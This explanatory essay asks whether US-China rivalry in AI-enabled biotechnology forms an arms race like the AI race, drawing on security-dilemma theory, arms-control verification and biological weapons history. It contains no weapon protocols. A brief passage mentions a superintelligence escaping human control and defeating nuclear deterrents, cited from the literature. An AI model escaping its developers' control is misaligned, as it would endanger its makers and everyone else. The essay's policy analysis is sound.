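# Is an AI-biotechnology arms race emerging, and would it work like the AI race?

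## What the question means: biotechnology, weapons and the AI race

"AI-biotechnology arms race" refers to rivalry between states, chiefly the United States and China, over biology and the artificial intelligence that speeds up biological research. Biotechnology is the use of living things, or parts of them such as enzymes and DNA, to make products and treat disease. Governments long treated it as a matter of health and industry, but many now treat it as a strategic asset. Lakshmy Ramakrishnan, writing for the think tank ORF Middle East, counts the United States, China, Japan, Australia, South Korea and India among the countries with national strategies that do so. Whether this rivalry is an arms race depends on what the rivals are building and whether each builds because the other does.

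### Reading, editing and writing DNA

DNA is a long molecule that stores hereditary information as a sequence of four chemical units, abbreviated A, C, G and T. Cells use stretches of that sequence, called genes, as instructions for making proteins, which carry out most of the cell's functions.

Modern biotechnology depends on reading, editing and writing this sequence. Sequencing machines read the DNA in a sample, such as blood or sewage, and record it as text. Reading a human genome, which has about three billion letters, cost around $100 million in 2001 and costs under $1,000 now. Editing tools change DNA inside a living cell. The best known, CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA (a molecule similar to DNA) to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen spot, and the DNA changes as the cell repairs the cut. Synthesis companies write DNA by making the molecule from a sequence that a customer sends as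 text, then shipping it to the customer.

Engineers combine these abilities in the design-build-test-learn cycle. Suppose a company wants yeast that produces a drug ingredient. Its scientists pick genes they expect to work (design), order the DNA and put it into yeast (build), grow the yeast and measure how much of the ingredient it makes (test), and use the measurements to pick better genes (learn). Then they repeat the cycle, often many times, because first guesses about biology are usually wrong. Every round costs money and takes weeks in the laboratory, so anything that improves the guesses is valuable.

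AI contributes mainly there, through two kinds of model. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes how they can help a user search the literature, reason through a laboratory protocol or work out why an experiment failed. Biological AI models learn from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures that proteins and other molecules form together, and Evo 2 models DNA at the scale of whole genomes, but neither can explain to a novice why an experiment failed.

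Language models and biological design tools pose different security risks. At a meeting whose findings the Federation of American Scientists (2026) published, several participants stressed that language models can make biological knowledge easier to get for a wide range of people, some of them malicious. Others worried more about biological design tools, which may let experts do things they couldn't do before. That second risk presumably matters more for rivalry between states, since a government with thousands of trained biologists gains little from a model that explains basic technique.

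Neither sort of model makes anything physical. A laboratory still has to build and test each design, and a promising drug has to go through animal studies and clinical trials. The Belfer Center report describes a stack of three layers (AI, biological data and manufacturing). A country that leads in AI may therefore not lead in biotechnology, because another country could have the factories.

### Three races under one name

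People who speak of an AI-biotechnology arms race may have any of three contests in mind.

In one sense, the race is commercial and scientific. Companies compete over drugs, patents and factories, universities compete over discoveries, and governments back their own side. China's new five-year plan aims for a biotech industry worth $522 billion by 2030, according to a trade publication article, *China's surging biotech sector represents both competition and lifeline for the US* (Williams, 2026). Chinese firms used to be known for "me-too" drugs, close variants of existing medicines, but are now moving beyond them. This shift has prompted fear in the United States and calls for tighter controls, according to *The next tech war?* (Lee, 2026). But unlike the Soviet missile force, China's biotech industry can also benefit the United States, which is why Williams's title calls it a "lifeline".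 Commercial rivals buy from each other and license each other's inventions, and patients gain from a good drug wherever it was invented.

States also compete over military uses of biology that fall short of weapons, including protecting troops against chemical and biological attack, treating the wounded, and improving soldiers' physical or mental performance. Ramakrishnan points to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian technology, including biotechnology, to the needs of the armed forces. NATO adopted its first international strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in 2024, and Russia invests in the same field to counter Western advances. In the United States, the National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) finds that AI and automated experimentation have sharpened old ethical questions about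 such work so much that they need to be re-examined. Most of this work is legal, but it can still alarm a rival, because a vaccine that protects soldiers from an enemy's germ would also protect them if their own side used that germ as a weapon.

The most serious meaning is a biological weapons race, in which states prepare germs or toxins to harm people, animals or crops because they believe their rivals are doing the same. Such programs would be illegal and secret, so states might well act on suspicion. A September 2026 commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative raises this concern in its title, *Trump-Xi Summit: Perception, Not Capability, May Drive AI-Bioweapons Risks*.

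People often misrepresent evidence for one of these contests as evidence for another. A jump in Chinese drug sales, for example, is not direct evidence of what is happening in Chinese weapons laboratories. But the contests overlap because they use the same skills and much of the same equipment.

### Arms race, security dilemma, dual-use

In an arms race, rivals build up military capability unusually fast, each in response to the other, as Britain and Germany did with their navies before the First World War. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a stricter definition, which the political scientist Michael Wallace set out in 1979. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25 percent, in two or more countries at once. The rivalry itself must also cause the growth, so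 a country that rearms quickly because its own generals or manufacturers want the money is not in an arms race.

A security dilemma is broader and more common. It arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond. Scharre recounts that in the First World War, German interest in chemical weapons grew partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered from a weapon that gave neither army much of an advantage. The response can also be an export ban, a closed database or a secret research program, so two states can be in a security dilemma without meeting Wallace's test.

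A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. In Ramakrishnan's example, the materials, tools and knowledge used to make a vaccine could also help someone who wants to cause disease. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* opens with a passage from the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which says that AI promises "nearly limitless potential in biology" but might also open new routes to harmful pathogens. When a technology is dual-use, it is hard to infer a rival's intentions from its equipment, a problem theorists discuss as "distinguishability".

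### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans, permits and lacks

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, or to help anyone else get them. Members that had stocks had to destroy them or convert them to peaceful use. More than 180 states belong, including the United States, China and Russia. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of such weapons in war.

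The BWC bans biological agents and toxins according to their purpose instead of listing forbidden germs. Its first article covers those of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other ...". For example, botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, but the treaty allows doctors to inject tiny doses of it to relax muscles and smooth wrinkles. A large stock of it with no medical or protective use would be a violation. The ban applies to toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so it covers toxins designed with AI as well as natural ones.

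The same wording permits a wide range of activity, including biodefense, meaning work to detect, prevent or treat biological attack. A biodefense laboratory may keep a deadly pathogen to test a vaccine against it. The treaty also gives members a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, which is in tension with today's export controls.

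The BWC has no way to verify that its members comply. It has a small support office but no inspectors, unlike the nuclear and chemical treaties, which have international inspectorates. Members have agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories and biodefense programs, but many do not file them, and no body has the power to verify the rest. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each hold a veto. Diplomats have tried for decades to add verification. Without it, a government that suspects a rival's laboratories has no neutral party to send to inspect them, which may be the best reason to expect a security dilemma in biology.

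### What people mean by the AI race

American officials speak of an AI race with China as a fact. The AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race", and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum as saying the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In 2024 a congressional commission called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as a capable human.

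These speakers have different contests in mind. Some want market share, some want better weapons, and some want to be first to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race of secrecy and denial, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race over whose systems the world adopts. It places American effort mostly in the first two and Chinese effort increasingly in the last two, which would mean the two countries are competing partly in different races.

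Many scholars deny that the AI race is an arms race. Their most common reason is that AI is not a weapon. Scharre likens it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* calls making AI tools largely a business competition. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, but that it could include one in military applications. Both the argument and the exception for military applications apply to biotechnology almost unchanged.

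Scharre's other argument, about spending, has held up less well. He cited an estimate of $5 billion for US defense research on AI in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", decided by whose military makes better use of the technology. Six months later, the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request sought $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics, compared with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). MeriTalk, a technology news outlet, found another $58.5 billion in the request for AI and joint command and control, about 4 percent of the total. The categories don't match Scharre's exactly, but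 growth on this scale would easily exceed Wallace's threshold.

Wallace's test requires a surge in American spending, which would happen only if Congress funded the request. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. The test also requires a matching surge in China, with each country's spending driving the other's. One of the officials who presented the American request cited the fighting in Ukraine as a reason for it. The spending figures therefore no longer rule out an arms race in military AI, but they don't establish that there is one.

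Another objection is that a race needs at least two competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who judges the story to be "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the actual race to AGI as one between companies, most of them American. All this rests on what China says and does in public, as Rendall and his co-authors acknowledge, and a secret program would look the same from outside.

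Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that there is no finish line. AI knowledge leaks, so when the leader speeds up, the others tend to speed up too. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival four months later. Yet Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race is dangerous because it can create one, as each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more. Scharre, too, prefers to call military competition in AI a "security dilemma", and he fears that militaries in a hurry will skimp on testing. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), however, write in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that "arms race dynamics are already observable" as armies try out AI in smaller wars. These writers disagree more about the label than about the danger. In biology, too, countries could keep responding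 to each other's precautions with more of their own long before anyone could show that there was an arms race.

### Why the evidence may point in different directions

The evidence on biology comes in several kinds, which measure different things. Theoretical models show when rivals would race, given assumptions about what they know and want. The history of twentieth-century weapons programs shows what frightened governments did, though with older science. Industrial figures cover the commercial contest but not secret work. The dates of government restrictions show whether one country's measures follow another's, but the later measure may have had domestic causes. Intelligence agencies make claims about hidden weapons work that outsiders can rarely check. Experiments measure how much AI adds to a person's ability in the laboratory, not what governments intend. Changes in the rules for risky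 research can show whether competition is reducing caution, and treaty talks show how much rivals will let each other see. Counts of drug licenses could show a fierce commercial race even if no country had biological weapons, and there are no arms-control inspectors to look for such weapons.

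## What theory predicts: the security dilemma in AI and in biology

Writers on the AI race and writers on biological weapons draw on the same Cold War article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). In it, Jervis asked why states that want only to keep what they have still arm against each other. His answer helps explain when one country's precautions will alarm another, and it makes predictions that evidence from biology could contradict.

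### How precautions turn into threats

No world government exists to make states keep their promises, so each has to guess what the others will do. Jervis illustrates the problem with the Stag Hunt, a story from the philosopher Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts his companions will go for the rabbit. If he voices his doubts, they have reason to doubt him too. States that would all prefer to disarm may arm for the same reason.

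States also face a problem that the hunters don't, the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself can also threaten other states. Bars on a house's windows don't threaten the neighbors, but when Britain built a navy large enough to protect its shipping, that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the British intended.

How strongly the security dilemma drives states depends mostly on what they would lose by holding back while a rival doesn't. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it responds. Jervis cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program believed the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic, so they wanted to start at once.

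Military technology matters too, in two ways. One is the offense-defense balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper. This balance helps determine whether an arms race dies down. Suppose a state can cancel every $10 its rival spends on attacking forces with $5 of defenses. At the same ratio, the rival needs only $2.50 to restore its position, and the additions soon become trivial. If canceling $10 instead takes $15, the rival's response takes $22.50, and spending keeps growing.

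Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, and those beliefs may be wrong. Before 1914, most European leaders thought attackers would win quickly. They armed heavily, recruited allies in advance and felt they had to strike first once war seemed likely. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. A government that wrongly believed a new biological weapon to be decisive could make a similar mistake.

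The other feature is distinguishability, which for Jervis means how easily outsiders can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A state that relies on forts, which can't be used to invade, shows its neighbors that it is peaceful. The neighbors also get some warning if it starts buying tanks, and all of the states could agree to ban tanks. But most weapons are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, for example, but Egypt needed them to attack Israel in 1973.

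The two features combine into four situations:

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and even peaceful states may strike first | A milder security dilemma: peaceful states can all be fairly safe |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

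Governments often worsen the security dilemma by misreading each other. In 1949, Senator Tom Connally and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. A government that thinks like this will take every objection to its own weapons as proof of hostility. Jervis also describes the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s, who blamed the First World War partly on mutual suspicion, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Some states that claim to be defending themselves are aggressive, and the theory provides no way to tell which.

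Biology clearly belongs in the top row of the table, because biodefense can look so much like weapons work. Its column is harder to settle. Jervis says attackers have the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Germs can't occupy land, so by that definition they give an attacker little advantage. But he was thinking of armies, and if the test is instead whether infecting people is easier than protecting them, an attacker who has picked one pathogen seems better placed than a defender who has to prepare for many.

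Nuclear weapons raised a similar difficulty. There was no real defense against them, but Jervis concluded that the threat of retaliation had much the same effect as a strong defense, since it made attack pointless. Biological weapons can't deter in the same way. A state can deter only with a weapon that others know it has, and *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) argues that near-universal membership of the BWC makes it untenable for a state to announce that it has biological weapons. A nuclear power could still threaten nuclear retaliation for a biological attack, but most countries have no nuclear weapons.

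### Why some technologies resist arms control

Two states that want to stop racing usually need a way to check on each other. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked why checking works for some technologies and not for others. They redefined distinguishability as whether military uses of a technology look different from civilian ones. This matters to an inspector because a cheating state will probably hide its weapons program inside an ordinary industry.

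A technology is highly distinguishable if its military version looks different, comes from a different production process, turns up in recognizable places and takes a long time to convert from the civilian one. Battleships are easy to distinguish because merchant ships don't carry heavy guns and armor. Military biology is hard to distinguish, partly because the dangerous agents are microscopic. Even the scientists doing the work may not know that it has a military use. Harris (2019), in *Dual-Use Threats*, describes Australian researchers who were looking for a contraceptive to control mice, as an alternative to pesticides. An inspector visiting their laboratory would have found a pest-control project. But the researchers unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus, and their 2001 paper showed how someone might construct a new and highly virulent pathogen.

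Integration, the second part of Vaynman and Volpe's theory, is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy as well as the military. It determines how much an inspection reveals. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones could also learn how the company makes its power systems, or which buildings to bomb in a war.

When distinguishability is low, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but high integration makes those inspections too risky to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

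They tested the idea on 24 technologies, and the most persuasive cases are technologies that changed over time. In 1964, talks on freezing the number of ballistic missiles failed, largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow refused the inspections that Washington wanted. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known sites. The two sides then agreed on limits without on-site inspections. Satellites changed in the opposite direction. From the 1970s on, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and businesses came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone, even though a plant that enriches reactor fuel can also make bomb material, because it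 is isolated enough that inspectors learn little about a country's other forces.

Vaynman and Volpe date biotechnology's entry into the dead zone, where their theory predicts that agreements fail, to 1953, the start of the revolution in molecular biology. Before then, states had agreed on the Geneva Protocol, whose ban on biological weapons covered only their use in battle, the most visible violation. The Biological Weapons Convention is an apparent counterexample, because states agreed to it after 1953. Vaynman and Volpe still count it as support, because its verification problems left it badly flawed. But if a failed negotiation and a signed treaty both confirm the theory, it is hard to see what would refute it.

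Chemical weapons are another reason for caution. Like biological weapons, they belong to small, specialized military units, while the related civilian technology is used across the economy. Yet the 1993 chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, and industry negotiated limits on what they may see. Vaynman and Volpe place chemistry outside the dead zone because chemical weapons have a narrow military role, but biological weapons do too. The theory gives good reasons why checking on biology is hard, but it doesn't show that it is impossible.

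General-purpose AI is probably in the dead zone as well. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the same test and find that AI's military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart and that both armies and businesses will use it widely. They make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and because no economy depends yet on a system that hasn't been built. That exception would end if superintelligence no longer required giant data centers, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to put it within reach of widely available hardware in the long run. Biology already lacks an obvious equivalent of the giant data center.

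### One choice with three sets of payoffs

Game theory can show more exactly when mistrust leads to a race. Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to race for a technology or hold back. The illustrative numbers below show how much one state values each outcome, and the same numbers apply to its rival.

| Outcome for this state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Useless weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
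| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The trust dilemma is another name for the Stag Hunt. If *p* is the chance that the rival shows restraint, then restraint is worth 4*p* on average, because it earns 4 if the rival also shows restraint and nothing if the rival races. Racing earns 3 if the rival shows restraint and 2 if the rival races, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than 2/3. A state that is 60 percent confident that its rival will show restraint will race, even though both would be better off if neither did.

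In the prisoner's dilemma, the only change is that racing alone now yields 5, more than mutual restraint. Racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than the 4*p* from restraint for any value of *p*. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that knows its rival will hold back still does better by racing. Jervis notes that this changes if the game is repeated indefinitely, since each side can then punish cheating later. He also suggests splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single act of cheating gains little.

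If the weapon is useless, restraint is worth 1.5 + 2.5*p* and racing is worth 0.5 + 0.5*p*, so restraint is always the better choice. Even a state that is certain its rival is racing does better to stay out, because copying a useless weapon only wastes money.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. A country that raced alone could provoke a preventive attack, lose control of what it built, or give a few people at home enough power to end its democracy. If so, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraint alone. (This assumes that each pair in their table lists the second player's payoff first, because otherwise the table contradicts their text.) With those values, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival holds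 back is more than one in nine, so even poor verification might be enough to justify it.

But this depends on leaders believing the numbers. A leader who expects to control superintelligence and dominate the world with it faces a prisoner's dilemma. Even a leader who takes the danger seriously may race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers a Chinese lead as bad as losing control, it will choose to build superintelligence.

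Commercial biotechnology doesn't fit any of the three columns well. Both countries get more drugs when both race, whereas mutual restraint would mean little investment in new medicines, and patients in both would suffer. But the commercial contest includes some prisoner's dilemmas. One country may gain by hoarding biological data, restricting exports or skimping on safety checks, while both lose if both do it.

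For biological weapons, the last column is the most plausible starting point, because Cross and Carus base their case against a weapons race largely on the weapons' poor military record. They think germs and toxins could still be useful for assassination, sabotage or attacks on crops, where secrecy matters more than scale. Such use is worrying, but a rival doesn't need its own arsenal to respond to it.

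Suppose leaders came to think that being the only side without biological weapons would be a disaster, so that the value of restraining alone fell from 1.5 to 0 while the other values stayed the same. Restraint would still be the better choice unless a government was more than about 86 percent sure that its rival was cheating.

Suppose those leaders also decided that AI had made the weapons effective, so that racing alone was worth 3 and a race on both sides was worth 2. The case of the useless weapon would then become a trust dilemma, in which a one-in-three suspicion that the other side is racing is enough to start a program. This could happen even if the weapons had not improved, as long as leaders believed they had.

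### Where biology differs from AI

The payoffs differ partly because being ahead brings different rewards in AI and in biotechnology. According to Katzke and Futerman, a decisive lead in AI would require a sudden jump in capabilities, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and the new system would have to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from doing that. But a small lead in AI can still grow into a large one, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. Drugs can't help to develop other drugs in this way, although the data from testing one may help with the next. Cross and Carus point out that no country has ever regarded biological weapons as its most important military capability.

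Rivals can also see more of what goes into AI than of what goes into a biological weapons program. They can count chips and look for data centers, although Rendall and colleagues warn that estimates of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. A biological weapons program may not have a stockpile to count. According to Cross and Carus, large programs have tended to rely on factories that could produce and fill weapons when needed, and no clear measure shows which side is ahead. This may make a race less likely to start, because politicians have no figures like those they used in the Cold War to frighten the public about bomber and missile "gaps". But it also makes suspicion harder to remove, because a government without biological weapons has no equivalent of a missile count or an empty silo to show its rivals.

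Physical work slows biology down, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI model almost at once. Cross and Carus quote a Cambridge researcher who calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point" in weapons development. In Jervis's terms, this delay is reassuring, because a state that fears a rival has time to look for better evidence before it responds. The delay is less reassuring when the rival has a large vaccine industry, because converting existing staff and equipment could take much less time than building up both from scratch.

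Private companies matter in both fields, but in different ways. In AI, the firms that sell chatbots are also trying to build the system that might prove decisive. A government that wanted restraint would have to impose it on these firms, and Rendall and colleagues find that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. With so many developers, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone.

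Drug companies have no comparable interest in weapons. They may lobby for subsidies or protection from Chinese competitors, but a biological arsenal would earn them little and could ruin them. Militarily useful programs need money, equipment and experienced organizations, so they are usually run by states. Governments that want to avoid a weapons race should therefore find it easier to do so. This does little to stop laboratories from discovering something dangerous by accident and publishing it, as the mousepox team did.

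The BWC bans biological weapons, while no treaty bans superintelligence. The ban makes racing alone less attractive, since almost everyone would condemn a state caught with biological weapons. But the treaty has no inspectors, so it may mainly make a determined cheat more secretive. It could even increase suspicion, because any secret program found now is proof of bad faith, whereas a rival's program before the treaty might have been legal and fairly modest. Cross and Carus think states have held back more because the weapons aren't useful than because they are banned. If they are right, the ban would do little to restrain states once the weapons became useful.

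Both AI and biotechnology can harm the country that uses them. A contagious pathogen can spread back to the country that released it, and COVID-19 recently showed every government how unpredictable a pandemic is. A superintelligence that escaped human control would be at least as dangerous to its makers as any pandemic, but nobody has experienced that, and Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The fear of self-inflicted harm should therefore restrain states more in biology than in AI, so long as they are thinking about contagious weapons. An attacker can aim toxins and other agents that don't spread from person to person, at least roughly.

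### Five predictions

Judging by structure alone, biology should produce a great deal of suspicion, fierce commercial competition and rather little racing for weapons. If the reasoning about the AI race does carry over, more than that should be visible. Each side should respond to the other, and its responses should make the other respond in turn. That leads to five predictions:

1. Governments will use their rivals' gains to justify spending more on biotechnology. Speeches that mention China or the United States are weak evidence, since officials who already want money have every reason to name a rival. Stronger evidence would be spending that rose soon after a rival's advance, on the same technology, and that would have been hard to explain otherwise.

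2. Restrictions on trade, data or research will draw counter-restrictions. Trade raises the cost of a quarrel, which ought to encourage restraint. But Jervis observed that mutual dependence also gives each side something to threaten the other with. A country that restricts exports to protect itself shows its customers how exposed they are, and they may look for a way to do the same to it. The prediction fails if the second country does nothing, or if it had planned its own measures before the first one acted.

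3. Governments will read defensive work as weapons work and answer it in kind. This is the prediction that comes closest to a true biological arms race, and it has two parts. Suspicion alone is not enough, because a government may suspect its rival and respond with a protest, better vaccines or nothing at all. The dilemma reaches its dangerous form only if the government starts or expands work that its rival would find just as threatening.

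4. Governments will loosen safety rules for fear of falling behind. In AI, Rendall and colleagues already find opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, arguing that rules would help competitors. Biology might be different, because an accident with a contagious pathogen could harm the country that had relaxed its rules. A government may also drop a rule because it is expensive or works badly, so the evidence has to show that competition was the reason.

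5. Agreements will fail on verification. In a special report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif pair the two conditions that make this likely: the dual-use nature of modern bioscience and the BWC's lack of monitoring and enforcement. If the dead zone explains the problem, negotiators should break down over how much inspectors may see, even when both sides would like a deal. If talks collapse because one government opposes treaties in general, or never wanted limits in the first place, politics is the better explanation.

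## The historical record: did states build biological weapons because rivals did?

Fear of a rival has helped start and enlarge biological weapons programs, but in the two cases historians know best, the rival had much less than people feared. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States armed against a German program that barely existed. The Soviet Union expanded its program around 1971, just as the United States was destroying its own weapons. In both cases, scientists and officials at home had their own reasons for wanting a program, so it is hard to say how much the fear mattered.

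### Counting secret programs

In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries that have organized biological weapons programs since 1900. Seven countries had programs between the world wars, and the number of active programs peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programs had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. As far as anyone knows, only the United States and the Soviet Union learned to spread germs on a large scale.

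These numbers come from records that governments have tried hard to hide. Only the United States and Egypt ever disclosed a biological weapons capability while they had one. For other countries, researchers depend on archives, captured documents, defectors and inspectors' reports. Carus (2017), in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, relied where he could on historians who had worked from primary sources. Anyone making such a count has to trace each accusation to its origin, because several published lists may repeat one unsupported claim. They must also decide what qualifies as a program. Testing germ bombs in the open air clearly does and making a vaccine doesn't, but much laboratory work falls in between.

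According to the most thorough public count, reported in an NTI essay collection (2024), 44 states have been suspected of having a biological weapons program since 1915. Of these, 23 had a program or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Governments deciding how to respond to a rival have therefore had to rely on suspicions that were probably wrong nearly half the time.

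Intelligence agencies have also missed real programs. Western governments seem to have had no idea how large Japan's was during the Second World War, and American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet one late in the Cold War. Even with hindsight, experts disagree about which countries had programs and how many existed at the peak. Cross and Carus refer to programs in Poland and Italy before the Second World War, but Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that neither country had an offensive one. Estimates of the peak number of programs range from eight in 1990 to ten in the late 1970s.

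Cross and Carus say that in most cases nobody knows precisely why a country began its program. Poland, for example, may have wanted to match a suspected Soviet program, or it may have wanted a weapon its agents could use secretly against an occupying army. So although the count shows that programs have been rare and mostly small, it can't show how many were responses to a rival.

### Arming against Germany

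In 1934, the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed published documents that supposedly showed German agents releasing harmless bacteria in the Paris Metro to learn how germs would spread. Historians doubt the story, but British officials took it seriously enough to ask scientists for advice. Britain started a program in 1937, and the United States followed in 1943. According to Cross and Carus, the Allies wanted to be able to retaliate if Germany used germs first. Britain made five million anthrax-laced cattle cakes that its bombers could have dropped on German pastures. Before the Normandy landings, American commanders wanted to inoculate their troops against botulinum toxin because of intelligence reports, although British experts saw no danger.

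Hitler had forbidden offensive work on biological weapons. The SS did some anyway, but German work was far less advanced than the Allies imagined. Japan, meanwhile, was attacking Chinese cities with plague.

This looks like a clear case of arming in response to a rival, even though the rival's program was largely imaginary. Cross and Carus are less sure, at least about the United States. Leading scientific advisers there already saw germs as a promising new weapon, and Cross and Carus think officials accepted poor intelligence about Germany because it justified what they wanted to do. But the advisers still had to persuade a government that was fighting a world war and had many other uses for its scientists. That would probably have been much harder without a German threat to point to.

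The Allied work then gave the Soviet Union a reason to expand its own program, which dated from 1928 and had other origins. German gas had killed tens of thousands of Russian soldiers in the First World War, and typhus had infected 20 to 30 million people during and after the civil war that followed. Zilinskas gives three reasons why Moscow put more effort into the program after 1945: the Red Army had captured scientists from Japan's main germ warfare unit, Soviet leaders had learned of the joint American, British and Canadian program, and they had read Theodor Rosebury's work.

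Rosebury, who had run a laboratory in the American program, published a popular book in 1949 about biological warfare and how to avoid it. Some former Soviet weapons scientists later said his writings were the main reason Moscow strengthened its program in the 1950s. Soviet fears had some basis. Slides from the University of Maryland (2019) quote a 1946 memo to President Truman, which said that using "atomic and biological weapons against the Soviet Union" would require careful consideration. A mistaken belief about Germany had thus helped produce the Allied program, which then helped produce a larger Soviet one.

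### The American renunciation of 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His government had concluded that these weapons had little military use, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Britain and France had also given up biological weapons and come to rely on nuclear weapons. In the terms of the earlier payoff table, the United States treated biological weapons as useless.

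The decision also made a treaty possible. British officials wanted to negotiate over biological weapons first, separately from chemical weapons (Cross, 2021). The United States agreed, and the result was the BWC.

If rivals arm mainly in response to each other, one side's disarmament should make the other less likely to arm. Nixon's decision was a good test, because the United States destroyed its stocks between 1970 and 1972 with American and foreign reporters watching. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four officials through former weapons laboratories that the US government was turning over to cancer research. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. By then, Moscow had decided to build far more biological weapons than before.

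### Why Moscow expanded its program

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in April 1972 and violated it from the day it came into force in 1975.

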